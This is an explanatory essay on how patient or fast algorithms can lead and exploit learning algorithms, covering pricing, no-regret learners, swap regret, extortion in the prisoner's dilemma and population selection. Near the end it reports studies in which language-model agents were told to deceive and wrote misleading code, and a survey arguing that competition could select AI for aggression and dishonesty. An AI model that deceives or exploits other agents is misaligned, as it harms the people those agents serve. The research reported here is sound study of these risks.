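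Against this learner, the algorithmic firm sets its price as a fixed proportion of the learner's. If it can react instantly, the most profitable proportion is about 92%. Ordinarily, the learner would lose 0.75 units of sales for each unit it added to its price. Because the algorithm follows each increase, the learner loses only 0.29, so customers appear less sensitive to its price than they are. The learner settles at a price of 1.73, while the algorithmic firm charges 1.60.

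The learner earns about 0.87 and the algorithmic firm about 1.07. Both earn more than under simultaneous pricing, and the learner also earns more than the informed myopic seller's 0.76. The proportional rule lets the learner find the desired price gradually, but it does not allow the algorithm to suddenly punish departures from the target. In the simulations, prices converged within ten periods on average if the learner's step size suited the algorithm's speed. Random changes in demand made prices noisier, but average prices still moved toward the same level.

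More forethought by both sellers may still raise their profits. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked people, and then language models, to design pricing rules for two-seller markets that ran for fifty periods. Models built to reason before answering reached higher prices than the human participants, and many of them chose tit-for-tat rules. Models without this ability undercut more often, and prices stayed low. The study compares reasoning ability rather than planning horizons. The gain also comes from weaker competition between the sellers, not from resisting a rival that has already committed.

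### Platforms that choose the sellers' technology

On a large online marketplace, the seller may have little say over its speed disadvantage, because the platform can decide how often sellers may change prices, which software they may use and how often they may replace their rules. Brown and MacKay (2025) therefore let a platform choose α and γ for one of two sellers, while the other stays slow and myopic. The platform maximises the sellers' combined profit plus weighted consumer surplus.

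If it values consumer surplus at least as much as profit, it allows neither speed nor commitment. If it gives consumer surplus half the weight of profit, it allows a modest speed advantage (α) of 0.23 and a commitment level (γ) of 0.71. At a quarter of the weight, it allows full commitment and an α slightly above 0.5. If it gives consumers no weight, it raises α to about 0.8, but no further, because more speed would push the slow seller's price above the level that maximises joint profit.

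A platform that also sells its own products, and cares only about those sales, gives itself full speed and full commitment. If it wanted to help the slow seller, it would give the other seller commitment with only a little speed. The slow seller maximises today's profit in every case, so what it earns relative to its competitor depends on the platform's aims. A court can also change the balance, as when a legal settlement stopped one petrol retailer from quickly observing its rivals' prices.

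### Online shops and German petrol stations

Sellers often differ in how quickly they change prices. For their 2023 paper, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two could change prices within an hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced weekly, early on Sunday morning.

The two fastest retailers responded when a weekly retailer changed a product's price, making 13% and 34% more price changes to that product over the next three days than they otherwise would have. They took roughly two to three days to respond, so their response stood for four or five days of each week before the weekly retailer could change its price again. In the 2025 model, this corresponds to an α of about 0.6 to 0.7, which is high enough for a fully committed firm to earn more than its share of collusive profit.

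For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Shipping and distribution costs did not explain most of the difference, though the slower retailers may have had less price-sensitive customers. Using their earlier model, in which firms do not commit beyond the current period, Brown and MacKay estimate that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4%.

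Both weekly retailers were among the five largest online sellers of allergy medicine, so slow pricing had evidently not driven them out. But repricing once a week doesn't make a retailer myopic. Four of the five had large chains of physical shops, and a slow schedule may have suited them for other reasons.

Direct evidence of coercion is harder to find. In an interview for WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more expensive?* (2026), MacKay said it was "quite possible" in several industries, but his research had not examined which companies do it. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) discusses a pending case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of manipulating other shops' pricing algorithms. According to the complaint, Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether competitors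 would follow its price increases. The alleged conduct resembles that of the leader in the second row of the profit table more than that of the coercive algorithm in the fourth. In the second row, the follower earns more than the leader.

Germany's petrol stations provide a better test of what one adopter can do alone. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the market after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations did not announce that they were using it, so the researchers looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

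Stations may have adopted algorithmic pricing because they expected to benefit, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters could mislead. Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's brand as a proxy for encouragement from headquarters, and estimated the effect of the adoption that this encouragement explained. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, report an average increase in margins of about 15% in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Stations with no local competitor saw no such increase.

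In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted the software, by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. If a station with a fast algorithm could coerce slower neighbours, margins should also have risen where only some stations adopted it. The speed gap may have been too small, since German rules make every station's prices public, or the software may not have posed the kind of threat that Brown and MacKay describe. In their 2023 paper, they suggest collusion or commitments on both sides as explanations.

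The pricing behaviour fits those explanations. Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase. The large gains went to owners whose local competitors had all adopted it too, and nothing in the study suggests that a lone adopter could raise margins by putting pressure on its neighbours.

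## Learning algorithms led by a patient opponent

Much commercial software doesn't know in advance what its options will earn, so it tries them, records the results and shifts towards whatever has earned the most. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most advertisers bidding on the search engine Bing behave much as such software would. This kind of learner may try an action just to find out what it earns, but it doesn't consider how its choice will affect what its opponent does later. The sellers that find a price by trial and error in Brown and MacKay's model are short-horizon in this way, and so are Kolumbus and Nisan's agents. An opponent who plans ahead can exploit this by controlling what the learner experiences.

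### Regret and swap regret

Computer scientists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. If *u*ᵢ(*a*) is what action *a* would have paid in round *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the action the learner took, its regret per round after *n* rounds is

(1/*n*) × [maxₐ Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*) − Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)].

A *no-regret* algorithm brings this figure down towards zero as *n* grows, whatever the opponent does. Always choosing the action with the best record so far doesn't achieve this, because an opponent who can predict the choice can make its payoff 0 every time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, describes a standard method called exponential weights, which chooses at random but favours actions with better records. In one version, an action's weight doubles each time its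 payoff would have been 1 rather than 0. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and *h* and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*). For three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

The comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed, even though the opponent might have played differently against a different learner. An algorithm can therefore have no regret even when its opponent has led it to a bad outcome.

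*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It is the most the learner could have gained by following a rule such as "play rock wherever I played scissors", with a separate replacement for each action:

(1/*n*) × max over *f* of Σ [*u*ᵢ(*f*(*a*ᵢ)) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)],

where *f* names the replacements. A learner with low swap regret also has low ordinary regret, since *f* may replace every action with the same one.

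### A leader that never changes its strategy

Suppose a no-regret learner repeatedly plays Chicken against a driver who always holds course. The learner gets 0 for yielding and −3 for holding. Its average regret must approach zero, which means it must eventually yield in almost every round, so the other driver averages nearly 4.

This works in general. Hartline explains that a leader that plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round gives the learner a stable environment, in which a no-regret learner settles on a best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the leader can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value, provided none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by a single mixture of its other actions. If the learner would be indifferent between two responses, the leader adjusts its strategy slightly so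 that the response the leader prefers is strictly better for the learner.

A patient player can lead a learning algorithm without announcing its commitment, because the learner responds to the payoffs it receives. In Chicken, by contrast, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it, and in Fershtman and Judd's model, owners gain nothing from rewarding managers for sales if the contract is secret. The leader does have to accept some crashes while the algorithm learns to give way.

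A no-regret learner also can't hold course for long to build a reputation for toughness, because each round in which it gets −3 instead of 0 adds 3 to its total regret.

### Up for half the game, then Down

A leader that varies its play can sometimes earn much more than its Stackelberg value. Hartline's example, which comes from Deng and colleagues, has a leader who chooses Up or Down and a learner who chooses Left, Middle or Right. The leader's payoff comes first, and the 0.1 stands for any small positive number:

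| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down against Right, but the learner's best response to Down is Middle. If the leader commits to playing Up with probability *p*, the learner prefers Middle when *p* is below 1/2, Right when it is between 1/2 and about 0.91, and Left above that. The leader gets −2 from Middle, 0 from Left, and 2 − 4*p* from Right. The learner chooses Right only when *p* is at least 1/2, so the leader never gets more than 0 from it, and the leader's Stackelberg value is 0.

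Now let the leader play Up for 500 rounds and Down for another 500, against a learner that picks whichever action has the best total so far:

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| **550** | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| **1,000** | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The leader earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 450, for a total of 900, or 0.9 a round. If the 0.1 were smaller, the learner would stop playing Left sooner and the leader's average would be closer to 1.

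The trick works because the learner gives old data the same weight as new data. Middle is the best response in every round from 501 on, but its record includes a loss of 500 from the first half, which takes the whole second half to offset. Exponential weights would shift between actions more gradually, with nearly the same result in a long game. Deng and colleagues prove that the strategy works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose record is clearly worse than the best. Most standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

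The learner's deployer would have trouble noticing the problem, because the learner's ordinary regret is zero. The learner earns 0 over the whole game, the same as it would get at the Stackelberg outcome or from the best single action in hindsight. But playing Middle instead of Right in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round. The deployer could also compare the two sides' earnings, which are 900 for the opponent and 0 for the learner.

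A learner that responded only to the leader's last move would have done better here. It would play Left after Up and Middle after Down, and the leader never earns more than 0 against either. But this approach doesn't work in every game. A goalkeeper who always dives to the side of the previous kick will concede every penalty to a kicker who alternates sides.

### A seller that starts by giving the product away

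Braverman and colleagues first found this weakness in a pricing problem. A seller offers a buyer one item per round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1/2. No fixed price earns the seller more than 1/4 per round on average.

Suppose instead that the buyer may bid either 0 or 1, and that a bid of 1 wins the item free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second. The buyer keeps a separate record of its gains and losses for each value of the item. When the item is worth 1, the buyer bids throughout. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second, so its total from bidding stays positive until the end and it keeps bidding. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time in the first half and loses 3/4 each time in the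 second, so it stops bidding two-thirds of the way through the game. The seller averages 1/3 a round, a third more than any fixed price would bring.

The seller can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 per round, the item's whole value to the buyer, by offering more possible bids and carefully timing the free and expensive periods. The seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

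The deployer can lose money here. A seller who charged a fixed price of 1/4 would leave the buyer a surplus of 1/4 a round, while the manipulating seller leaves almost nothing. The buyer's records would also show that it paid 1 for items worth 1/2. Braverman and colleagues point out that this looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since a buyer mid-game can't tell whether high prices are temporary.

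Refusing to bid more than the item is worth partly protects the buyer. In the example, it limits the seller to 7/24 a round, or about 0.29. A better algorithm also compares the buyer's results with what the buyer would have earned by bidding as though the item were worth less. This comparison would show that the buyer with a value of 1/2 would have earned more by stopping when the buyer with a value of 1/4 did. Against this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

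### Separate records for each action

A similar change protects the learner in the Up–Down game. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that runs one no-regret algorithm for each action. Each algorithm covers the rounds in which the learner plays that algorithm's action, and learns whether another action would have done better in those rounds. The learner combines the algorithms' recommendations so that it consults the algorithm for Right, for example, with the same probability that it plays Right.

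When this learner moves from Left to Right after round 550, it starts a nearly fresh record for the rounds in which it plays Right. The leader is now playing Down, so the record quickly shows that Middle would have earned 1 a round while Right earned 0. The losses Middle would have made in the first half are in Left's record, so they no longer count against Middle. The learner moves to Middle, and the leader loses 2 a round instead of gaining 2.

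Hartline's proof that low swap regret limits the leader in every such game follows the same reasoning. It groups the rounds by what the learner played. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the leader used Up and Down in some proportion. If the learner's swap regret is close to zero, Right must be close to a best response to that proportion, so the leader could have got about the same payoff by openly committing to that proportion. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value, so the leader can't average much more than that in this or any other group of rounds.

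Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold a leader to its Stackelberg value in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if a learner's swap regret doesn't vanish, there is some game in which a leader can keep earning more than that value. In some games, low ordinary regret is enough. A learner with only two actions, as in Chicken, has low swap regret whenever it has low ordinary regret. In zero-sum games, the leader's extra gain is the learner's loss, so low ordinary regret limits it directly. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, show that a penalty taker can still gain a little from a goalkeeper who learns, even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy, but the gain per kick shrinks towards zero.

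The extra protection takes longer to achieve. By Hartline's bounds, a learner with ten actions needs about ten times as many rounds to guarantee a given level of swap regret as to guarantee the same level of ordinary regret. Even a small amount of swap regret can let the leader gain a lot. Suppose Up gives the leader 1 if the learner answers Left and 0 if it answers Right, while the learner gets 0 from Left and 0.01 from Right. Down gives both of them 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but if it always plays Up and the learner answers Left half the time, the leader gets 0.5 per round. The learner's swap regret is only 0.005 per round, so it has little incentive to learn faster.

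Low ordinary swap regret also isn't enough to prevent manipulation in games where players have private information, such as auctions, or make several moves in sequence, as in bargaining. A negotiator who makes two yes-or-no decisions and says yes half the time in each may be mixing "yes, yes" with "no, no", or "yes, no" with "no, yes". These different plans have the same averages, so it is unclear which plan a swap should replace. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines profile swap regret, which resolves this ambiguity, and proves that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in such games. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for keeping it low. However, calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently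 in every case. A deployer can therefore install a learner with this guarantee but may be unable to tell from another learner's history whether that learner has been manipulated.

### What the leader has to know

In the examples so far, the leader knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that without this knowledge, no method works against every no-regret learner. The proof uses two games that look identical to the leader and differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the leader chooses, some no-regret learner keeps the leader below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

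This result offers a deployer little reassurance, because the proof matches each leader with a learner that hides its payoffs from that specific leader, which off-the-shelf software doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues show that a leader who knows enough about the update rule can work out the learner's payoffs from how it moves, and then lead it as before.

A mean-based learner's long memory, which the Up–Down leader exploits, also makes the learner harder to study. To find out how it would respond to a new strategy, the leader must play that strategy long enough to shift the learner's average. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which the number of rounds a leader needs to find its Stackelberg strategy against such a learner grows exponentially with the number of actions. Against any learner with low swap regret, the number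 grows only polynomially. Low swap regret, which stops a leader from getting more than its Stackelberg value, can therefore also help the leader reach that value sooner. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) offers a compromise for leaders facing mean-based learners. The leader makes small changes to its past play, watches the response, and settles for a strategy that no small change would improve.

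Even a leader who knows everything may be unable to find the best manipulation. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff against a mean-based learner. This result concerns the hardest games. A leader can still profit from a manipulation that isn't the best, and some manipulations, such as giving an item away and then charging for it, take little computing power.

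It is unclear how often anyone does this in practice. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that search engines change the minimum price even for an advertiser with no competitors, but this is far from showing that search engines lure bidders in and then overcharge them.

### What better record-keeping leaves in place

A learner with low swap regret looks no further ahead than an ordinary one. It still ignores its influence on the opponent, and differs only in how it sorts its past results. A deployer who is losing money to an Up–Down leader can therefore fix the problem by switching to such a learner, without giving up a short horizon. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the leader's best long-run reply to this learner is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, so the leader no longer has a reason to use elaborate timing.

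The opponent will still get its Stackelberg value against the learner, which gives deployers a reason to stop using learners. Brown and colleagues show that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), if both sides use learners with low swap regret, at least one side could do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. As with the pricing algorithms, a fixed rule that doesn't plan replaces the learner, though the deployer must know the game well enough to choose that rule.

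Deployers can also keep the learner and change its goal, as the employer in Chicken did by deducting 4 points for yielding. An ordinary learner on the other side will learn to yield from experience, without knowing about the deduction. But if the other driver never yields, the employer will get −3 a round for as long as the deduction stays in place. Holding will still look like the right choice in the learner's own records, because they include the deduction.

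## Whether exploiters take over a population

An exploiter that earns more than its victim gives other deployers a reason to copy it. As the copies spread, exploiters meet each other more often, and a strategy that works against an accommodating opponent may do badly against a copy of itself. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they discovered a very effective form of exploitation in 2012.

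### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can force the two long-run scores into a fixed relationship, whatever the other player does. An *extortioner* uses this to claim most of the gains from cooperation:

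extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1),

where χ is the extortion factor. To enforce a factor of 3, the extortioner can cooperate with probability 11/13 after a round in which both cooperated, 1/2 after a round in which only it cooperated, 7/26 after a round in which only the opponent did, and never after both defected.

An extortioner using this strategy cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The opponent gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 and 5, an average of 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. An opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score therefore drifts towards full cooperation, and the extortioner gains three times as much from the change as the opponent does. Press and Dyson found that every such opponent in their numerical tests ended up cooperating fully,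 but they didn't prove that this always happens.

The extortioner needs no foresight, since it looks back one round and follows fixed probabilities. A far-sighted opponent could refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, which would lower its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. But refusal works only if somebody is watching and willing to revise the extortioner's strategy. If the extortioner's owner has, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", the far-sighted opponent also does best to cooperate fully. They prove that a longer memory wouldn't help it either.

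Two extortioners do badly against each other. Neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so once both defect, they keep defecting and each get 1 point per round.

### Winning every match and still dying out

Suppose a large population has a share *x* of extortioners with a factor of 3, the rest always cooperate, and agents meet at random. An extortioner then averages 3.73 − 2.73*x* and a cooperator averages 3 − 1.09*x*. These are equal when *x* is 4/9, so extortioners spread to 44% of the population and stop. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, find the same kind of coexistence in a closely related game and show that less gullible strategies can then invade the mixture.

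One such strategy is "Pavlov", which repeats its last move if it scored well and switches if it didn't. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, matched it against a relative of extortion that holds any opponent's score at 2. This coercive strategy beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2. But in a population containing both, every player scores 2 against a coercer, while against a Pavlov player, another Pavlov player scores 3 and a coercer only 2.45. Pavlov therefore earns more on average whatever the proportions, and it drove the coercers extinct from every starting mixture Adami and Hintze tried.

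They also found a forgiving, error-prone cooperator that the coercive strategy does displace, though narrowly, by 2.125 to 2.11. The advantage disappeared once strategies could mutate. Slightly altered copies of a coercer no longer coerce, and populations that began with only coercers evolved into cooperators.

Hilbe and colleagues let populations explore every strategy with a one-round memory and found that, with their payoffs, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a small group, deployers compare an exploiter with only a few other agents, and it never plays against itself, so the harm it does to those agents matters much more than its own score. In larger groups, extortioners mainly helped cooperation get started. They can spread by chance among agents that always defect, because they score the same as those agents, and cooperators can then displace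 them.

The strategies that do best in large populations are close to the reverse of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define a *generous* strategy as one that cooperates fully with a cooperator and otherwise accepts a lower score than its opponent. For each point a generous player loses relative to full cooperation, its opponent loses some fraction of a point, which measures how firmly the strategy punishes. In a population of *N*, when payoffs affect copying only weakly, no newcomer has a better than random chance of replacing a generous strategy of this kind if that fraction is at least

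(*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1).

With ten agents the threshold is 0.58, and in very large populations it approaches 0.5. With two agents it is 1, which no generous strategy reaches. A generous strategy must therefore punish defectors, but it can lose every match to them and still avoid being replaced. In simulations of 100 agents, populations that started with extortion moved to generosity. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) caution in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that this generosity may not last, because other strategies can subvert generous ones and restart the cycle.

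These results all assume that exploiters and victims belong to one population. Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, hosts and symbionts, in which hosts play only against symbionts. When both sides adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. Adapting slowly helped the hosts because fast-adapting hosts would have switched to defecting outright against cooperative symbionts, and cooperation would have collapsed. A marketplace that rarely changes its terms is in a similar position to the hosts if its sellers' software adjusts daily. Becoming common does not limit exploiters' success in this setting, because they never play against each other.

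People are harder to extort than adaptive software. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortioners out-earned every human they faced but earned less than generous players did, because the humans refused to cooperate fully even though this lowered their own earnings. A myopic agent told only to maximise its score wouldn't do that. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports that extortioners earned more than generous players. Rewards for beating the other player also make extortioners harder to discipline, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

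### Chicken when every driver can commit

A similar calculation applies to commitment in Chicken, where two yielding drivers get 2 each, a driver who holds against one who yields gets 4 to the other's 0, and a crash gives both −3. Suppose that a share *x* of a large population has visibly thrown away the steering wheel, and that the rest are flexible and best respond. A flexible agent gets 0 from a committed one. Two flexible agents average 2 each, either because both yield or because chance decides which of them gives way. The average payoffs are then:

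- committed agent: 4(1 − *x*) − 3*x* = 4 − 7*x*
- flexible agent: 2(1 − *x*) + 0*x* = 2 − 2*x*

They are equal when 5*x* = 2, or *x* = 0.4.

| Share committed | Committed agent earns | Flexible agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| **40%** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **70%** | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Committed agents spread until they make up 40% of the population and decline above that. Committing gains 2 against a flexible agent (4 instead of 2) and loses 3 against a committed one (−3 instead of 0). The expected gain and loss are equal when the committed share is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. If each driver lost 18 in a crash instead of 3, committed agents would stop spreading at 10%.

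Flexible agents survive here because they give way to committed rivals. An agent that best responds to a committed rival could always copy what the rival is doing, so it does at least as well as a second committed agent would in its place. Where yielding is strictly better than crashing, the flexible agent does better. Agents that yield can therefore always invade a population made up entirely of committed agents.

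The agents survive, but everyone's average earnings fall from 2 to 1.2. At that point, a deployer gains nothing by switching to a committed agent, and a far-sighted agent that yields to committed rivals also earns 1.2.

The limit of 40% assumes a large population. With *N* agents, of which *k* are committed, the committed agents earn more than the flexible ones as long as *k* is less than 0.4*N* + 1. In a market of two or three firms, they earn more even when only one flexible agent remains. With three firms, the last flexible agent averages 0 and the two committed ones average 0.5. If its deployer copies the more successful firms, all three end up with −3. If the deployer instead worked out what its own firm would earn after switching, it would keep the flexible agent.

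The result also assumes random matching. If committed agents meet each other more often than they would by chance, they crash more and spread less. Suppose a fraction *r* of every agent's encounters is with its own kind and the rest are random. The limit becomes (2 − 7*r*)/(5 − 5*r*), which is 29% when *r* is 0.1 and zero when *r* reaches 2/7. If committed agents are all on one side of a market and meet only flexible agents on the other, they never crash, and every deployer on their side gains by committing.

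Commitments must also be visible to give an advantage. If nobody can tell a committed agent from a flexible one, flexible agents can respond only to the overall chance that an opponent will hold. While fewer than 40% of agents are committed, flexible agents hold just often enough to bring that chance to 40%. Every agent then earns 1.2, so the share of committed agents can drift anywhere up to 40%.

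The outcome changes if a committed agent can tell which kind of agent it faces. Suppose it holds against flexible agents but shares the road with other committed agents, averaging 2 with them. It then earns 4 − 2*x*, while a flexible agent earns 2 − 2*x*. Since the committed agent earns 2 more at every value of *x*, flexible agents disappear. The committed agents' gain is temporary, because once every agent is committed they all average 2, as they did when none were.

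However, a flexible agent could forge the committed agents' mark. It would then get 2 from them and 4 from any flexible agent that believed the mark. Once forgeries are common, the mark no longer shows that its bearer will hold firm. Adami and Hintze found that coercers that recognised and cooperated with one another could displace agents that always defect only if the coercers started with more than 20% of the population. When the defectors could also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the coercers needed more than 69%.

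Agents may not need official identification to recognise each other. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including some trained by simulated evolution. The trained strategies that best resisted invasion had developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves that identified a player to its own kind. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise total payoff. In markets for AI agents, the Agent Cards that Ao and Wu describe might make recognition easier.

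### Users who copy more successful users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tests selection among language models by simulating 512 users who copy one another's choice of assistant. Each user starts with one of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, "Collective" or "Selfish". The model writes a strategy in words, then turns it into code, which plays for 20 rounds in a group of 4 or 64. In each generation, a user compares results with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if the two did equally well and at most 73% if the other did better.

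The groups played three games. In the first, players contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the second, at least half the group must pay to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
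|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fund** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Disaster prevention** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* attributes the better results in small groups to chance in how the groups are formed. If half the users are Collective, an average of one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, does very well and attracts imitators, but this almost never happens with groups of 64. Contributors also get back a smaller share of their own contribution as the group grows, from 1/2 in a group of four to 1/32 in a group of 64.

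Theory also predicts that generous strategies do worse in large groups. In *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021), generous strategies needed larger populations to dominate as groups grew from two players to five. In groups of ten, they died out at every population size tested, from 10 to 1,000. A large population therefore favours generosity only if its members interact in small groups, where a player can punish one defector without hurting everyone else.

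Selfish strategies didn't always lower welfare. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the share of Collective users fell to 12% in the shared-resource game with groups of four, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups. In groups of 64, welfare in the shared fund was even lower than before, at 1%.

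These simulations show that copying successful users can spread behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. They are less informative about threats, because players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated, so nobody can announce a commitment or single out a victim. The users also have no switching costs or brand loyalty, both of which would slow the process in a real market. "Selfish" describes an agent's goal, not its horizon. Many of the Selfish strategies take later rounds into account, cooperating for a while and then defecting in the last round, when nobody can respond.

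### Programs that opponents can read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the agents' strategies are visible. Agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs that play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing its moves. The programs play ten rounds unchanged, and then both agents can study what happened and rewrite their code. Each pair goes through this cycle ten times.

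The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points if the opponent takes one.

The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents, even though they were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead. The cooperative agents focused on writing code to block whatever had worked against them in the previous round. They are therefore a poor stand-in for an agent that gives in to every credible threat, and their resilience suggests that being willing to cooperate is less dangerous than being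 unable to respond to exploitation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, all cooperative agents or all deceptive ones, and the starting proportions determined which one resulted. Simple reciprocal strategies work well in the prisoner's dilemma and are easy to write, which may explain why cooperation could survive there but not in the Coin Game.

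The calculation uses fixed average payoffs from two-player games, so it can't show how agents would adapt to a changing population. The programs also used their opponents' code less than the set-up allowed. They relied on it most in the first set of rounds and afterwards responded mainly to how the opponent had played. Readable code lets agents make commitments, but most of these agents apparently treated it as more information about an opponent who would soon change.

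### Whether competition favours aggression

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that competition could select for AI systems that are prone to conflict. According to the paper, evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, aggression, risk-seeking, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders in humans, and training AI systems in competitive settings with many agents could favour the same traits. The paper distinguishes selection from competition, which can be intense even where nothing adapts. If deployers never compare or replace agents, a type of agent can lose to exploiters for years without becoming less common.

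The population models support part of this argument. Aggressive agents spread when rare, and they can take over when there are few competitors, when they recognise each other, or when they face a separate population of victims. In a large mixed population, becoming common usually stops them from spreading further. The traits on the survey's list also have different effects. A readiness to punish protects Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategies from defectors, so selection for mild vengefulness might reduce exploitation, while selection for spite would increase it.

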